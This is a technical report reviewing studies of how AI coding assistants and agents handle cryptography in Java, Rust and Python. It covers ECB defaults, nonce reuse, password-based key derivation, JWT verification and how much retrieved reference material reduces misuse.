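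The iteration figure almost certainly understates the problem, because Mousavi and colleagues counted only programs with fewer than 1,000 iterations as misuse. Rahaman and colleagues use the same minimum and take it from RFC 8018, the internet standard for password-based cryptography. The number dates from 2000, when computers were far slower. Whited now requires at least 600,000 iterations for PBKDF2, 600 times the number needed to pass this test.

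Version A, the weakest way of making a key, is missing from the table. In four key-derivation programs, GPT-4 used Java's plain hashing interface instead of the one for deriving keys. Mousavi and colleagues classed this as choosing the wrong interface and removed the programs before looking for misuse, so it isn't counted among the misuses. Including the four programs would leave the overall rate at 86%.

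### How "AES" becomes ECB

Java programmers choose a cipher by passing a short piece of text to the library. The full form names the algorithm, the mode and the padding (the rule for filling up the last block):

```java
Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding");   // AES in GCM mode
Cipher.getInstance("AES");                 // AES in ECB mode
```

The second line leaves out the mode, so the library uses ECB, which encrypts each block separately and reveals which blocks are equal. Oracle's *JDK Providers Documentation* confirms that two of Java's standard cryptographic providers default to ECB for many symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Oracle recommends always specifying all three parts, and warns that using ECB on several blocks of data could lead to "trivial and full disclosure of confidential data". *Add note to Cipher javadoc about using full transformation*,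 an entry in the OpenJDK issue tracker, is a request to put similar advice in the reference page for the `Cipher` class, where programmers are more likely to see it.

A user who asks for "AES encryption in Java" can therefore get ECB from an assistant that translates the request word for word. If the user asked for AES-GCM, the same line of code would be a substitution, and searching for "ECB" would not find it. Searching for `"AES"` would produce false alarms, because Java programs also use that string to label a key, which does not affect the mode.

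Mousavi and colleagues found ECB mode in 86 of the 89 programs that GPT-4 wrote for ordinary symmetric encryption, where the prompt named neither a cipher nor a mode. They think Java's default to ECB explains part of this. It can't explain all of it, because their published example specifies `AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding`.

Another group of prompts in the same study was almost identical, except that it asked for symmetric encryption "in CBC mode". Mousavi and colleagues recorded no insecure mode in the 86 programs they analysed for these prompts, so naming the mode seems to have been enough to eliminate ECB.

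But it didn't produce secure encryption. CBC needs an unpredictable starting value, the *initialization vector*, for every message. The prompts didn't mention this, and GPT-4 used a predictable value in 71 of the 86 programs. Two messages that begin with the same text then also begin with the same encrypted blocks. Some of these cases may be artificial, since a third of the prompts asked only for decryption, and a program that only decrypts needs a ready-made message and starting value to show that it works. Without those prompts, the count is 43 of 58.

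### Newer models on the same tasks

In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this test with newer models: the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an older open-weight model. They kept 12 of the original functions, nine from Java's cryptographic library and three for secure connections. Each function had three differently worded prompts. For each prompt, they collected 30 programs from each model under each of 11 conditions, which differed in the help the model received. This gives 12 × 3 × 30 × 11 × 2 = 23,760 programs.

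Lu and colleagues first checked whether each program was *valid*. A valid program compiles, after small repairs such as adding a missing import, and uses the interface that the task requires. They then looked for 13 types of misuse in the valid programs, using CryptoGuard and a manual review. One misuse was enough for a program to count as misused. With no help beyond the task itself, the results were:

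| | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Valid | 973 (90.1%) | 1,019 (94.4%) |
| Valid programs with misuse | 569 (58.5%) | 373 (36.6%) |
| Valid and free of detected misuse, as a share of all programs | 37.4% | 59.8% |

GPT-4's misuse rate on the same 12 functions was about 66%, based on Mousavi and colleagues' counts. The two studies used different reviewers and slightly different instructions, so the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 is approximate, but it is large enough to suggest real progress.

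Because of the validity rule, the misuse rates for key derivation cover only programs that use the required interface. A program that makes its key with a single SHA-256 hash doesn't use that interface, so it is counted as invalid, along with programs that failed to compile, and not as misuse. A model that replaced every key derivation function with a fast hash would have a very low validity rate for that task but no recorded misuse.

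Neither model misused public-key encryption or digital signatures, and GPT-5.5 also made no detected mistakes in random-number generation. GPT-5.5's failures were mostly in key derivation, key storage (saving a key or other secret in a password-protected file) and secure sockets (encrypted connections to a server). The usual mistake with secure sockets is failing to check that the server is the intended one. Llama did worse. For six of the 12 functions, including key derivation and ordinary symmetric encryption, every valid program it wrote contained misuse.

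Lu and colleagues point out that the difficult tasks involve several security decisions that the prompt doesn't mention. To derive a key, for example, a program needs a suitable salt, enough iterations and a safe way to receive the password. The results for digital signatures fit this explanation. GPT-4 misused them in more than half of its programs, nearly always by choosing a key that was too short. That mistake involves only one outdated number, and the newer models no longer make it.

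Some of the remaining misuse may be less serious than it looks. Lu and colleagues told the models to include a main function "to test" each program, which encourages sample passwords in the code. A single misuse determines a program's label, so a program with a random salt, plenty of iterations and a sample password in its test code gets the same label as one with a fixed salt. This particularly affects key storage, where a hard-coded password was the only type of misuse Mousavi and colleagues had found.

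### A general instruction and retrieved advice

In one condition, Lu and colleagues added a general request for security. They told the model that it was a senior software engineer, that it must always write secure, modern code, and that it should "avoid insecure or outdated algorithms and modes". In the others, they supplied reference material from a collection of 2,954 short passages, which came from Java's documentation, official developer guides, a community security guide, working code examples and a list of misuse patterns. Search software, called a *retriever*, picked the five passages that best matched the task and inserted them into the prompt.

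Lu and colleagues compared four retrievers. BM25 matches keywords, while the other three use *embeddings*, which represent text as lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings can match even if they share few words. In another condition, one of the researchers chose the passages by hand. Each of the last four conditions limited the Qwen retriever to one kind of source.

| Help given to the model | Misuse, Llama-3.3-70B | Misuse, GPT-5.5 |
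|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| General security instruction | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| All sources, BM25 | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| All sources, Jina embedding | 25.8% | 5.6% |
| All sources, Qwen embedding | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| All sources, OpenAI embedding | 29.5% | 7.4% |
| Passages chosen by hand | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| Java documentation only | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Developer guides only | 39.4% | 14.0% |
| Code examples only | 21.4% | 10.5% |
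| Misuse patterns only | 29.5% | 0.0% |

(Several of these rates come from subtracting a reported reduction from the starting rate, so they may be off by 0.1.)

The general instruction halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate but lowered Llama's by only 5.2 percentage points. The wording may be part of the reason, since it includes a warning about bad algorithms and modes but doesn't mention fixed salts or hard-coded passwords. GPT-5.5 may be better at working out what else "secure" requires. Still, more than one in six of GPT-5.5's valid programs had a misuse, so asking for security in general terms did not reliably produce it.

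Reference material helped more. All three embedding retrievers lowered Llama's rate by about 30 points, and GPT-5.5 fell to 5.6% with the Jina retriever. The type of material also seems to matter. Java's documentation was the least useful source for both models, perhaps because it describes a function's salt parameter without making clear how to choose a salt, while a complete example includes the code that generates one. The ranking of sources is uncertain because there were only 36 different prompts, and the 30 programs written for each one are not independent tests. When Lu and colleagues allowed for this, only one of the eight differences between a single source and the full collection was clearly distinguishable from zero.

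That exception was GPT-5.5 when given the misuse patterns, where Lu and colleagues found no misuse in 1,016 valid programs. Each of the 13 patterns describes a mistake, its consequences and how to avoid it. The result is partly circular, because they took the patterns from Mousavi and colleagues' work and graded the programs against the same 13 mistakes. A model that is told not to use a constant salt, and is then graded on whether its salt is constant, has been given part of the grading criteria. The test can't show whether the model would avoid a mistake that isn't on the list, such as using 10,000 iterations of PBKDF2, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no evidence about unseen vulnerabilities.

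The same overlap may have helped some of the other conditions. The misuse patterns make up less than half a percent of the full collection but 13.9% of the passages that the Jina retriever selected. Jina had the lowest misuse rate of the four retrievers for both models.

Still, GPT-5.5 had no misuse when told what to avoid, so it can evidently write the secure version of all these programs, and its failures without help don't come from an inability to use the library. Models don't follow such a list automatically, since Llama received the same patterns and still had misuse in 29.5% of its valid programs. GPT-5.5's validity rate was 94.1%, almost the same as with no help, so it didn't reach zero misuse by writing fewer usable programs. That rate was, however, below the 100% it reached with the full collection and the same retriever.

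A rule such as "generate a new random salt" is closer to a specified design than a request for secure code is. The result therefore gives some reason to expect GPT-5.5 to follow a design that names its scheme and parameters. The evidence is indirect because none of the key-derivation prompts named PBKDF2, set an iteration count or asked for anything else the model could have replaced.

### How far the results carry over

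One researcher reviewed all the valid programs, which must have numbered around 20,000. The researcher judged each program before seeing CryptoGuard's findings and then re-examined every disagreement, which should have caught many mistakes. Without a second reviewer, though, there is no way to measure how consistent the judgements were. A second reviewer might well have disagreed on borderline cases, such as sample passwords in test code.

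Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, so it wrote each program without first working through the problem. Many programmers use such models with reasoning on, which might lead the model to work out the salt and the iteration count before writing any code. If so, the 36.6% would overstate the misuse those programmers can expect. The study did not test the model with reasoning on.

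Each model had a single attempt at a short, self-contained program. Coding agents can compile, test and revise their code, which Lu and colleagues suggest could improve both validity and security. Validity seems likely to improve, because the agent can use compiler errors to fix its code. But a program with a fixed salt compiles, runs and derives the same key every time, so the agent would need a separate security check to detect the flaw.

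## Authenticated encryption: 240 Rust programs with the algorithm named

An experiment from April 2026 comes closer to testing a specified design than the two Java studies do. The researchers asked three models to write encryption code in Rust, a language with an unusually strict compiler. Every prompt named the library and the algorithm, which was either AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. Each program had to supply its own key and nonce.

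The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder. The researchers wrote four prompts for each of the two algorithms. One stated only the task, one added constraints, one told the model to reason step by step before writing code (a *chain-of-thought* prompt), and one stressed security. They collected ten programs for each combination of model, algorithm and prompt, for a total of 240.

Only 56 of the 240 compiled, or 23.3%. The models had very different strengths:

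| Programs that compiled | AES-256-GCM | ChaCha20-Poly1305 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

(The researchers print these counts out of 60, but each model wrote 80 programs, split evenly between the two algorithms.)

A program that doesn't compile wastes the programmer's time, but the failure is obvious. The danger lies in programs that compile and encrypt badly.

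### What the compiled programs did

The researchers checked the 56 programs with an analyser they wrote for this purpose, which searches source code for patterns that indicate misuse. None of the programs used a deprecated interface, an unauthenticated cipher or a weak random-number generator. One reused a nonce, and another had a key written into its source code. Gemini wrote both programs, which used ChaCha20-Poly1305.

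No compiled program replaced the algorithm that the prompt had named. The library's design partly explains this. In RustCrypto's *aes-gcm 0.10.3*, one of the standard Rust encryption libraries, the programmer writes `Aes256Gcm`, which fixes the cipher, key length and mode, whereas a Java programmer who writes `"AES"` and forgets the mode gets ECB. The Rust library also adds the tag during encryption, and its decryption function returns the message only if the tag matches. A model that uses this library as intended therefore can't produce unauthenticated encryption by leaving something out.

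The task was also easier than the example request at the start of this report, because it involved no password and so needed no salt or work factor.

Gemini's program used ChaCha20-Poly1305 as requested, but its hardcoded key was the text "an example very very secret key.", which has exactly the 32 characters the cipher needs. The same text appears in a usage example in an older version of the library's documentation, docs.rs' *Crate chacha20poly1305*, so anyone could look it up. An attacker who suspected careless copying could try it first. A programmer might also recognize the key as a placeholder, since it contains the word "example", and replace it before using the program.

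### What a repeated nonce gives away

In the other flawed program, Gemini generated the nonce properly, using the operating system's secure generator, but then used it for two encryptions. Simplified, the pattern looks like this:

```rust
let nonce = ChaCha20Poly1305::generate_nonce(&mut OsRng);
let first = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, message_one)?;
let second = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, message_two)?;  // same nonce, same key
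```

Both ChaCha20-Poly1305 and AES-GCM use the key and the nonce to produce a *keystream*, a sequence of random-looking bytes, and combine it with the message using XOR. XOR compares two values bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Any value XORed with itself is zero, so XORing a message with the same keystream twice restores the message.

With the same key and nonce, both messages get the same keystream K. Write P₁ and P₂ for the two messages (the plaintexts) and C₁ and C₂ for their encrypted versions (the ciphertexts). Then:

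C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K

C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ K ⊕ P₂ ⊕ K = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An eavesdropper who has only the two ciphertexts can XOR them, which cancels the keystream and leaves the XOR of the two messages. In *RFC 8439*, the specification of ChaCha20-Poly1305, Nir and Langley (2018) call nonce uniqueness the most important security consideration for implementers.

Suppose a company encrypts the decisions "HIRE" and "FIRE" with the same key and nonce. In hexadecimal, with an arbitrary keystream:

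| | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Keystream | 3A 91 5C E7 |
| "HIRE" | 48 49 52 45 |
| "HIRE", encrypted | 72 D8 0E A2 |
| "FIRE" | 46 49 52 45 |
| "FIRE", encrypted | 7C D8 0E A2 |
| XOR of the two encrypted messages | 0E 00 00 00 |
| XOR of the two original messages | 0E 00 00 00 |

The eavesdropper can see from the three zeros that the last three letters match. If they learn that the first message was "HIRE", they can XOR it with the last line and read the second message in full. Even without knowing either message, they can guess a likely word in one and check whether the other turns into readable text.

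Reusing a nonce also compromises integrity. GCM computes each tag by hashing the encrypted message with a secret value H, then XORing the result with a mask that depends on the key and nonce. XORing two tags with the same nonce removes the mask and leaves an equation from which an attacker can work out H and forge tags, as Packt's *16.2 GCM security* explains. H depends only on the key, so the attacker can keep forging messages until the key changes. ChaCha20-Poly1305 derives a new authentication key from every nonce, which limits forgeries to the repeated nonce.

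Human programmers have made this mistake in important software. For *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries* (2016), Böck, Zauner and colleagues scanned the internet and found 184 HTTPS servers that repeated GCM nonces, which let attackers forge traffic on those connections.

Gemini's program is less harmful than this, at least as written. Both of its encryption calls take a variable called `plaintext`, and the second adds *associated data*, which the tag protects against tampering but the cipher does not encrypt. If the variable holds the same text both times, the XOR is all zeros and an eavesdropper learns only that the message was repeated. The program looks like a demonstration of two ways to call the library. It becomes dangerous if a programmer uses it for real messages and keeps the single nonce. An ordinary functional test would miss the problem because both messages would still decrypt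 correctly.

The fix is to generate a new nonce with `generate_nonce` before each encryption. Random nonces can still repeat by chance, and the library documentation on docs.rs cites NIST's limit of 2^32 encryptions per key. At that limit, there are about 2^63 pairs of messages, and the random 12-byte nonces in any pair match with probability 1 in 2^96. The chance of a repeat is therefore about 1 in 2^33, or one in 8.6 billion.

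### Where the figure of 57% comes from

The researchers report that their analyser found vulnerabilities in 57% of the compiled programs. This figure refers to 32 programs that called `unwrap()` on the result of a cryptographic operation, and does not measure how well they encrypted data.

In Rust, a function that can fail returns either a value or an error. Calling `unwrap()` on the result takes the value if there is one and otherwise stops the program. If a server decrypts incoming messages this way, an attacker can crash it by sending a damaged message. The researchers rate this as a medium-severity flaw because it could make a service unavailable.

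Stopping at a bad tag doesn't weaken the encryption, because the program reveals nothing and accepts no forged data. For a small tool that decrypts files on its owner's computer, stopping may be the right response, although a clear error message would be more helpful. None of DeepSeek's 20 compiled programs stopped this way, compared with 32 of the 36 from other models.

For encryption, two of 56 programs were flawed, or 3.6%. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 12.1%.

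### The programs that did not compile

The security of the remaining 184 programs is unknown because the researchers analysed only those that compiled. For ChaCha20-Poly1305, the results cover only 15 of 120 programs, all written by Gemini. The analyser searches text, so the researchers could still have learned something from the programs that didn't compile. Even a count of how many named a different cipher would have helped.

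The compiler may also have filtered out programs that substituted weaker cryptography. If a program used a library for AES in CBC mode instead of the requested algorithm, and the researchers' test project included only the libraries named in the prompts, the program would have failed to compile and dropped out of the results. About 12% of the failures involved references to modules or names that the compiler couldn't find. Some of these could be substitutions, or they could all be mistakes in using the right library. Lu and colleagues' validity rule excludes plain-hash programs in a similar way.

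In practice, a programmer would fix the error in these programs or ask the assistant to fix it, and the design could change at that point. For example, if the line that generates a random nonce doesn't compile, replacing it with a fixed value would remove the error. An older usage example for the AES-GCM library on docs.rs uses a fixed nonce made from the text "unique nonce". A comment says that the nonce must be unique for each message, but someone in a hurry could easily copy the line and ignore the comment. The experiment stopped before any repairs, so it didn't measure how often this would happen.

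### A function that does exist

The researchers attribute 41.3% of the failures, or 76 programs, to "API hallucinations", meaning calls to functions that don't exist, and give `generate_nonce()` and `Nonce::generate()` as examples. But `generate_nonce` does exist. Gemini's program with the reused nonce called it and compiled, and the researchers used it in a prompt. It also appears in the usage examples for both RustCrypto libraries, the one for AES-GCM and *chacha20poly1305 0.10.1*.

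The function is easy to call incorrectly, however. It belongs to a *trait*, a named group of functions that a Rust program has to import before using them:

```rust
use aes_gcm::{aead::{AeadCore, OsRng}, Aes256Gcm};

let nonce = Aes256Gcm::generate_nonce(&mut OsRng);
```

If the programmer leaves `AeadCore` out of the first line, the compiler reports that it can't find the function `generate_nonce`, much as it would if the function didn't exist. The older usage example has a fixed nonce, so it doesn't import `AeadCore`. A model that learned its import line from that example and its nonce line from a newer one would write a program that fails this way.

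The library's interface has also changed between versions, so a call that is correct for one version can fail with another. In the version that the compiled program used, `generate_nonce` takes a random-number generator as input. In a later pre-release, documented in docs.rs' *aead 0.6.0-rc.1*, it takes no input. RustCrypto's newer documentation, *ChaCha20Poly1305*, uses `Nonce::generate()`, the other function on the researchers' list.

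This affects how to interpret the failures, but not the number of programs that compiled. Some of the 76 programs may have called functions that no version of the library had. Others may have lacked an import or been written for a different version, which a programmer can fix quickly. The published categories don't separate these cases, so the 41.3% is a poor measure of how often the models invented functions.

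The same doubt affects the result for chain-of-thought prompts. Only 4 of the 60 programs written for these prompts compiled, compared with 21 of 60 for the plain prompt, 17 for the security-focused one and 14 for the one with added constraints. The researchers attribute 82.1% of the chain-of-thought failures to invented functions, mostly for generating nonces. They think that reasoning first led the models to identify what a secure program needs, such as a fresh nonce, and then guess the name of a function that provides it. This is plausible, but if the function exists and the program only failed to import it, the model's knowledge of the library was better than this explanation suggests.

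### Ten near-copies of each program

The researchers ran the models at *temperature* zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so ten answers to one prompt are nearly identical.

DeepSeek's programs for the same algorithm and prompt compiled or failed together. It wrote ten for each of eight combinations, and all 20 that compiled came from two of them. GPT-4o's programs were not always exact copies of each other, since in some combinations only some of the ten compiled. But 240 programs from 24 combinations still provide much less evidence than 240 independent programs would.

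The 56 compiled programs came from at most 14 combinations: two for DeepSeek, up to four for GPT-4o and up to eight for Gemini. If the 56 were independent, finding no substitutions would be compatible with a true substitution rate of up to about 5%. If they count as only 14 programs, the limit rises to about 19%. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out that these models replace a named algorithm in one program out of ten.

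Near-copies also weaken the comparison between prompts. The reported difference is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the test treats the 60 programs for each prompt as independent. Each set of 60 comes from only six combinations of model and algorithm, and ten near-copies from DeepSeek make up almost half of the plain prompt's 21 successes.

The best result in the experiment came from GPT-4o with the security-focused prompt for AES-256-GCM. All ten programs compiled, as they had in an earlier run. The researchers suggest that explicit security constraints work reliably when a model can use the library well. But the second run adds little evidence, because the same prompt should produce much the same programs at temperature zero.

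All three models are well behind current ones (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and each had a single attempt with no access to a compiler. The 23.3% is therefore very weak evidence of how often today's coding agents would produce working code. The experiment also can't show whether newer models are better at keeping to a named design.

### Two false alarms from CodeQL

The researchers also ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, on the 56 compiled programs. It raised two alerts, both false and both about the same GPT-4o program. The program creates an array of 12 zeros, overwrites them with random bytes and uses the result as the nonce. This is normal in Rust, where an array must be initialised before it can be filled. CodeQL did not account for the random bytes and warned about a hardcoded value.

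CodeQL also missed both real flaws, the reused nonce and the hardcoded key. The researchers conclude that general-purpose analysers are insufficient for this kind of code and report a 100% false positive rate for CodeQL. However, that rate is based on two alerts, both false, about one program, and CodeQL had only two serious flaws to find. The researchers used one standard set of checks for Rust and acknowledge that custom checks for nonces could do better.

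The researchers' own analyser found both flaws, but it caught the hardcoded key only after they improved its search pattern. A fairer test used 20 short programs that they had translated from a Java benchmark. The analyser found 14 of the 18 flaws and raised no false alarms. It missed two of the six fixed nonces and two of the six hardcoded keys because it detects such values only when they appear directly in the code.

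The researchers checked every alert from their analyser by hand, which guards against false alarms but doesn't reveal flaws the analyser missed. More than two of the 56 programs could therefore be flawed.

### When the question contains the weak design

In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) tested prompts that already contained insecure code. They gave ChatGPT, running the now several-generations-old GPT-3.5, 100 questions about encryption in Java from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each question had an accepted answer and included code that broke at least one of 13 security rules, for example by using ECB mode or a fixed key.

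They first pasted each question unchanged into ChatGPT and asked for an answer with a code example. Only three of the 100 answers were free of violations. ChatGPT carried nearly every insecure choice from the questions into its answers and added four new ones.

Someone who asks why their DES code throws an error has in effect named DES, and an assistant that fixes the error and keeps DES has done what they asked. This is almost the reverse of substituting a weaker algorithm for the one requested. Sometimes the person has no choice, because another program expects the old format. In a larger sample of 400 posts, Firouzi and Ghafari found 59 in which developers were worried about working with code in other programming languages. When the old format is required, an answer that keeps the weak cipher may be the only one that works, though it should come with a warning.

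Firouzi and Ghafari then asked for a "secure" solution, and 42 of the 100 answers were free of violations. For the rest, they asked ChatGPT whether each line containing a violation was secure, which resolved another 26. More general instructions, such as to make sure that every line was secure, did not help. ChatGPT could evidently recognise many of these flaws, but only when pointed to the line, which is of little use to a programmer who doesn't know where the problem is. Newer models seem better at finding such flaws without this help. In *Beyond Rules*, Masood and Vargas Martin (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini outperformed conventional static analysers at detecting cryptographic misuse on two of three benchmarks.

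Of the 32 answers that still had a violation at the end, 30 used CBC mode. Firouzi and Ghafari counted every use of CBC as a violation because a forum post rarely shows where the code will run, although they accept that CBC can be safe when no client and server are exchanging messages. A more lenient count would exclude some of the 30, but not all. One question was about a chat application, where an attacker could alter messages in transit. ChatGPT still recommended CBC, but it had recommended GCM when Firouzi and Ghafari asked the same question earlier.

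One prompt came close to specifying a design. It asked for a secure algorithm, mode and initialization vector, ruled out hardcoded secrets, and required both confidentiality and integrity. ChatGPT replied with AES in GCM mode and a random 12-byte nonce, which met the requirements for the encryption itself. But the program also hardcoded the password "Password1", which the prompt had ruled out, and used a fixed salt, "deliciously salty". It made the key by joining the salt, username and password and hashing the result once with SHA-256, which a comment in the code described as "a secure method". With this method, a user called "user1" with the password "password" would get the same key as a user called "user" with the password "1password".

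## Home-made cryptography: a user study and two coding agents

ChatGPT made that key with a home-made construction. Programmers wrote such code long before they had AI assistants, so it helps to compare people with and without one. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison using an early model.

### Encrypting a string with and without an assistant

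Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people and kept 47, mostly university students, after excluding those who failed a screening question or quit. They told participants to expect "a series of security-related programming problems". Of the 47, 33 had access to an assistant built on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model many generations behind today's, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web and install any library.

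One task was to write two Python functions, one to encrypt a string with a given key and one to decrypt it. The task did not specify a cipher or mode. Perry and colleagues rated an answer partially secure if it lacked authentication or handled padding badly, and insecure if it used an unsafe cipher, mode or library.

| Encryption task | With assistant (33) | Without assistant (14) |
|---|---|---|
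| Secure | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) |
| Partially secure | 5 (15%) | 4 (29%) |
| Insecure | 17 (52%) | 2 (14%) |
| Unknown, or no usable answer | 4 (12%) | 2 (14%) |

(The head counts come from the published percentages.)

The difference in insecure answers is statistically significant (p = 0.017). Most of the 17 used a trivial cipher, such as one that swaps each letter for another, which anyone can break by counting letters. In the assistant group, 22 of the 33 answers lacked authentication, and the assistant contributed to 19 of those omissions. One participant had programmed for 48 years and had taken a computer security class. The assistant gave him AES in EAX mode, which provides authenticated encryption, but the function it wrote returned the encrypted text without the authentication tag. He assumed he didn't need the tag and submitted the code.

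Another task asked for a function that signs a message with a given ECDSA key. ECDSA is a widely used digital signature algorithm. The holder of a private key creates the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Each signature needs a new secret number, and an attacker who can predict that number can work out the private key. Only one of the 33 participants with the assistant wrote a fully secure function, compared with three of the 14 without it (p = 0.039). The usual mistake was poor randomness from the library the assistant had picked. The documentation of such libraries often warned that they were insecure.

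This result is weaker evidence about the assistant's effect than the p-value suggests. Poor randomness was about equally common in both groups, at 20 of 33 and 9 of 14. The groups differed more in how many people submitted work that Perry and colleagues couldn't rate, 12 of 33 against 2 of 14. The task specified the algorithm but not the library or the source of randomness, so a badly chosen library was a poor default rather than a substitute for something the task had specified.

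Participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did on each of the five tasks that Perry and colleagues analysed. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, although the second figure comes from only two people. One participant said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

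The overall finding is fragile because the study had so few participants. When Perry and colleagues controlled for experience, student status and security training, and corrected for testing several factors at once, the effect on the encryption task narrowly missed significance, as did the pooled effect across the five tasks (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) compares the study with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, who found only 10% more security bugs when people wrote C code with an assistant.

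The participants knew that the tasks concerned security, but only 1% of their prompts to the model contained any words about security or safety. Perry and colleagues therefore measured what an old model wrote by default and how often people noticed the flaws.

### Two coding agents in 2026

Current products make different choices. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, tested two coding agents. Claude Code ran Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Codex ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4, though newer models have since overtaken both. Each agent built the same web application six times, three times with FastAPI, a Python framework, and three with Next.js, a JavaScript one. In each session, six prompts added features in turn, from user accounts to production settings.

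The prompts described the features in detail but didn't say how to hash passwords or which libraries to use. The agents were consistent about passwords:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, FastAPI | bcrypt (3 of 3) | PBKDF2, 210,000 rounds (3 of 3) |
| Passwords, Next.js | bcrypt (3 of 3) | scrypt (3 of 3) |
| Signed login tokens | library (6 of 6) | hand-written in at least 2 of 6 |

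All 12 applications used a password hash, which fits what Rashidi and Singh and colleagues found for other recent models. Claude Code installed a hashing package, while Codex called functions that come with Python and Node.js, so both relied on vetted code. The agents differed more on login tokens, because Codex sometimes wrote the token code itself.

Nine of the 12 applications let a user register with the password "a", which is too weak for even a slow hash to protect. None limited repeated login attempts.

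The prompts did name a cryptographic design in two places. They asked for login tokens in a standard format called JWT, and for the application to check incoming messages from another service with HMAC-SHA256, a message authentication code built from SHA-256. Codex wrote its JWT code by hand but still used the JWT format, so it made no substitution there. Claude Code passed 80% of the tests for incoming messages and Codex passed 90%, and Ong and Vikati list signature checks among the features that failed in some Next.js sessions. They don't report whether the failing code accepted a forged message or only returned the wrong error number, so we can't tell from these results how faithfully the agents followed the named design.

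The paper also has some inconsistencies. The model behind Codex is GPT-5.4 in the methods section but GPT-5.3 above the code samples. One passage says Claude Code used the PyJWT library in four sessions, but the table of sessions lists it in two. Ong and Vikati partly attribute Codex's slightly lower score on FastAPI to PBKDF2, but say elsewhere that PBKDF2 passed the password test. These inconsistencies don't affect the main contrast, which appears in every version of the counts. Three sessions per combination are enough to show a strong habit, but not to estimate how often Codex writes its own token code.

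Four scanning tools, Bandit, Semgrep, pip-audit and npm audit, reported no issues in any session. Pip-audit and npm audit only compare a project's packages with lists of known vulnerabilities, so they couldn't have found a flaw in hand-written code.

### An iteration count with the wrong label

Codex's PBKDF2 code generated a random 16-byte salt and set the work factor on a line with a comment:

```python
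210_000,  # OWASP-recommended iterations
```

OWASP, a non-profit whose guidance many web developers follow, recommends a number of PBKDF2 rounds that depends on the hash function used. Gupta, in *The Complete Guide to Password Hashing*, gives OWASP's figures as of November 2026 as 600,000 rounds with SHA-256 and 220,000 with SHA-512. According to Bitwarden's *KDF Algorithms*, the password manager also uses 600,000 rounds by default, a number it credits to OWASP. The figure of 210,000 appears in Security Boulevard's *bcrypt vs argon2 vs scrypt vs pbkdf2* (2026) as the minimum for SHA-512. Codex used SHA-256, so it seems to have applied an older SHA-512 recommendation to the wrong hash function.

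The error gives an attacker about 2.9 times as many guesses per second as the recommended setting would. This is small compared with the factor of millions between a slow hash and a fast one. The error is also not a substitution, since the prompt set no number. The comment may do more harm than the number, because a reviewer who reads it has little reason to check the number. Ong and Vikati reproduced the comment without a correction.

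They also wrote that 210,000 rounds meets NIST's standard for deriving keys from passwords. It does, but the standard dates from 2010 and, as Gupta points out, recommends a minimum of only 1,000 rounds.

Codex's code stores the number of rounds next to each hash, so a site can raise the number later and rehash each user's password when they next log in.

### What a hand-written token has to check

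After a user logs in, the site sends the browser a token, and the browser returns it with every request. A JWT is one such token, with three parts separated by dots. The header specifies the signing algorithm, the payload holds facts such as the user's number and role, and the signature lets the site detect changes to either. Without the signature, a user could change their role from "user" to "admin". The header and payload are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who holds the token can read them.

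Creating a token is the easy half. Here is a minimal Python function that checks one:

```python
import base64, hashlib, hmac, json, time

def decode(part):
    return base64.urlsafe_b64decode(part + "=" * (-len(part) % 4))

def verify(token, secret):
    header, payload, signature = token.split(".")
    if json.loads(decode(header)).get("alg") != "HS256":
        raise ValueError("unexpected algorithm")
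    expected = hmac.new(secret, f"{header}.{payload}".encode(),
                        hashlib.sha256).digest()
    if not hmac.compare_digest(expected, decode(signature)):
        raise ValueError("bad signature")
    claims = json.loads(decode(payload))
    if claims["exp"] <= time.time():
        raise ValueError("expired token")
    return claims
```

The first check concerns the algorithm. The JWT format allows the value "none" for tokens without a signature. If a program uses the header to determine how to check the token, an attacker can write "none", leave the signature empty and claim to be an administrator. A related attack works on sites that sign with a private key and check with a public one. The attacker labels the token "HS256", the code for HMAC-SHA256, and signs it with the public key, which anyone can obtain. A program that trusts this label then uses the public key as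 the HMAC secret, and the signature matches.

One of Codex's Python tokens lacked this check, and Ong and Vikati warn that it doesn't defend against the "none" attack. However, a program that ignores the header and always computes HMAC-SHA256 will still reject an unsigned token. From their description, Codex's code seems to have worked this way, in which case it would be safe from the attack until someone added a second algorithm.

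The signature comparison is easier to get wrong. Codex's Python code compared the two values with `==`, which can stop at the first byte that differs, so a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure this could find a 32-byte signature one byte at a time, in at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses rather than up to 2^256, though each guess must be repeated many times to average out the noise. Ong and Vikati note that such an attack is difficult over a network. Calling `hmac.compare_digest` fixes the leak because it takes the same time wherever the values differ. Codex used the equivalent Node.js function in its Next.js token.

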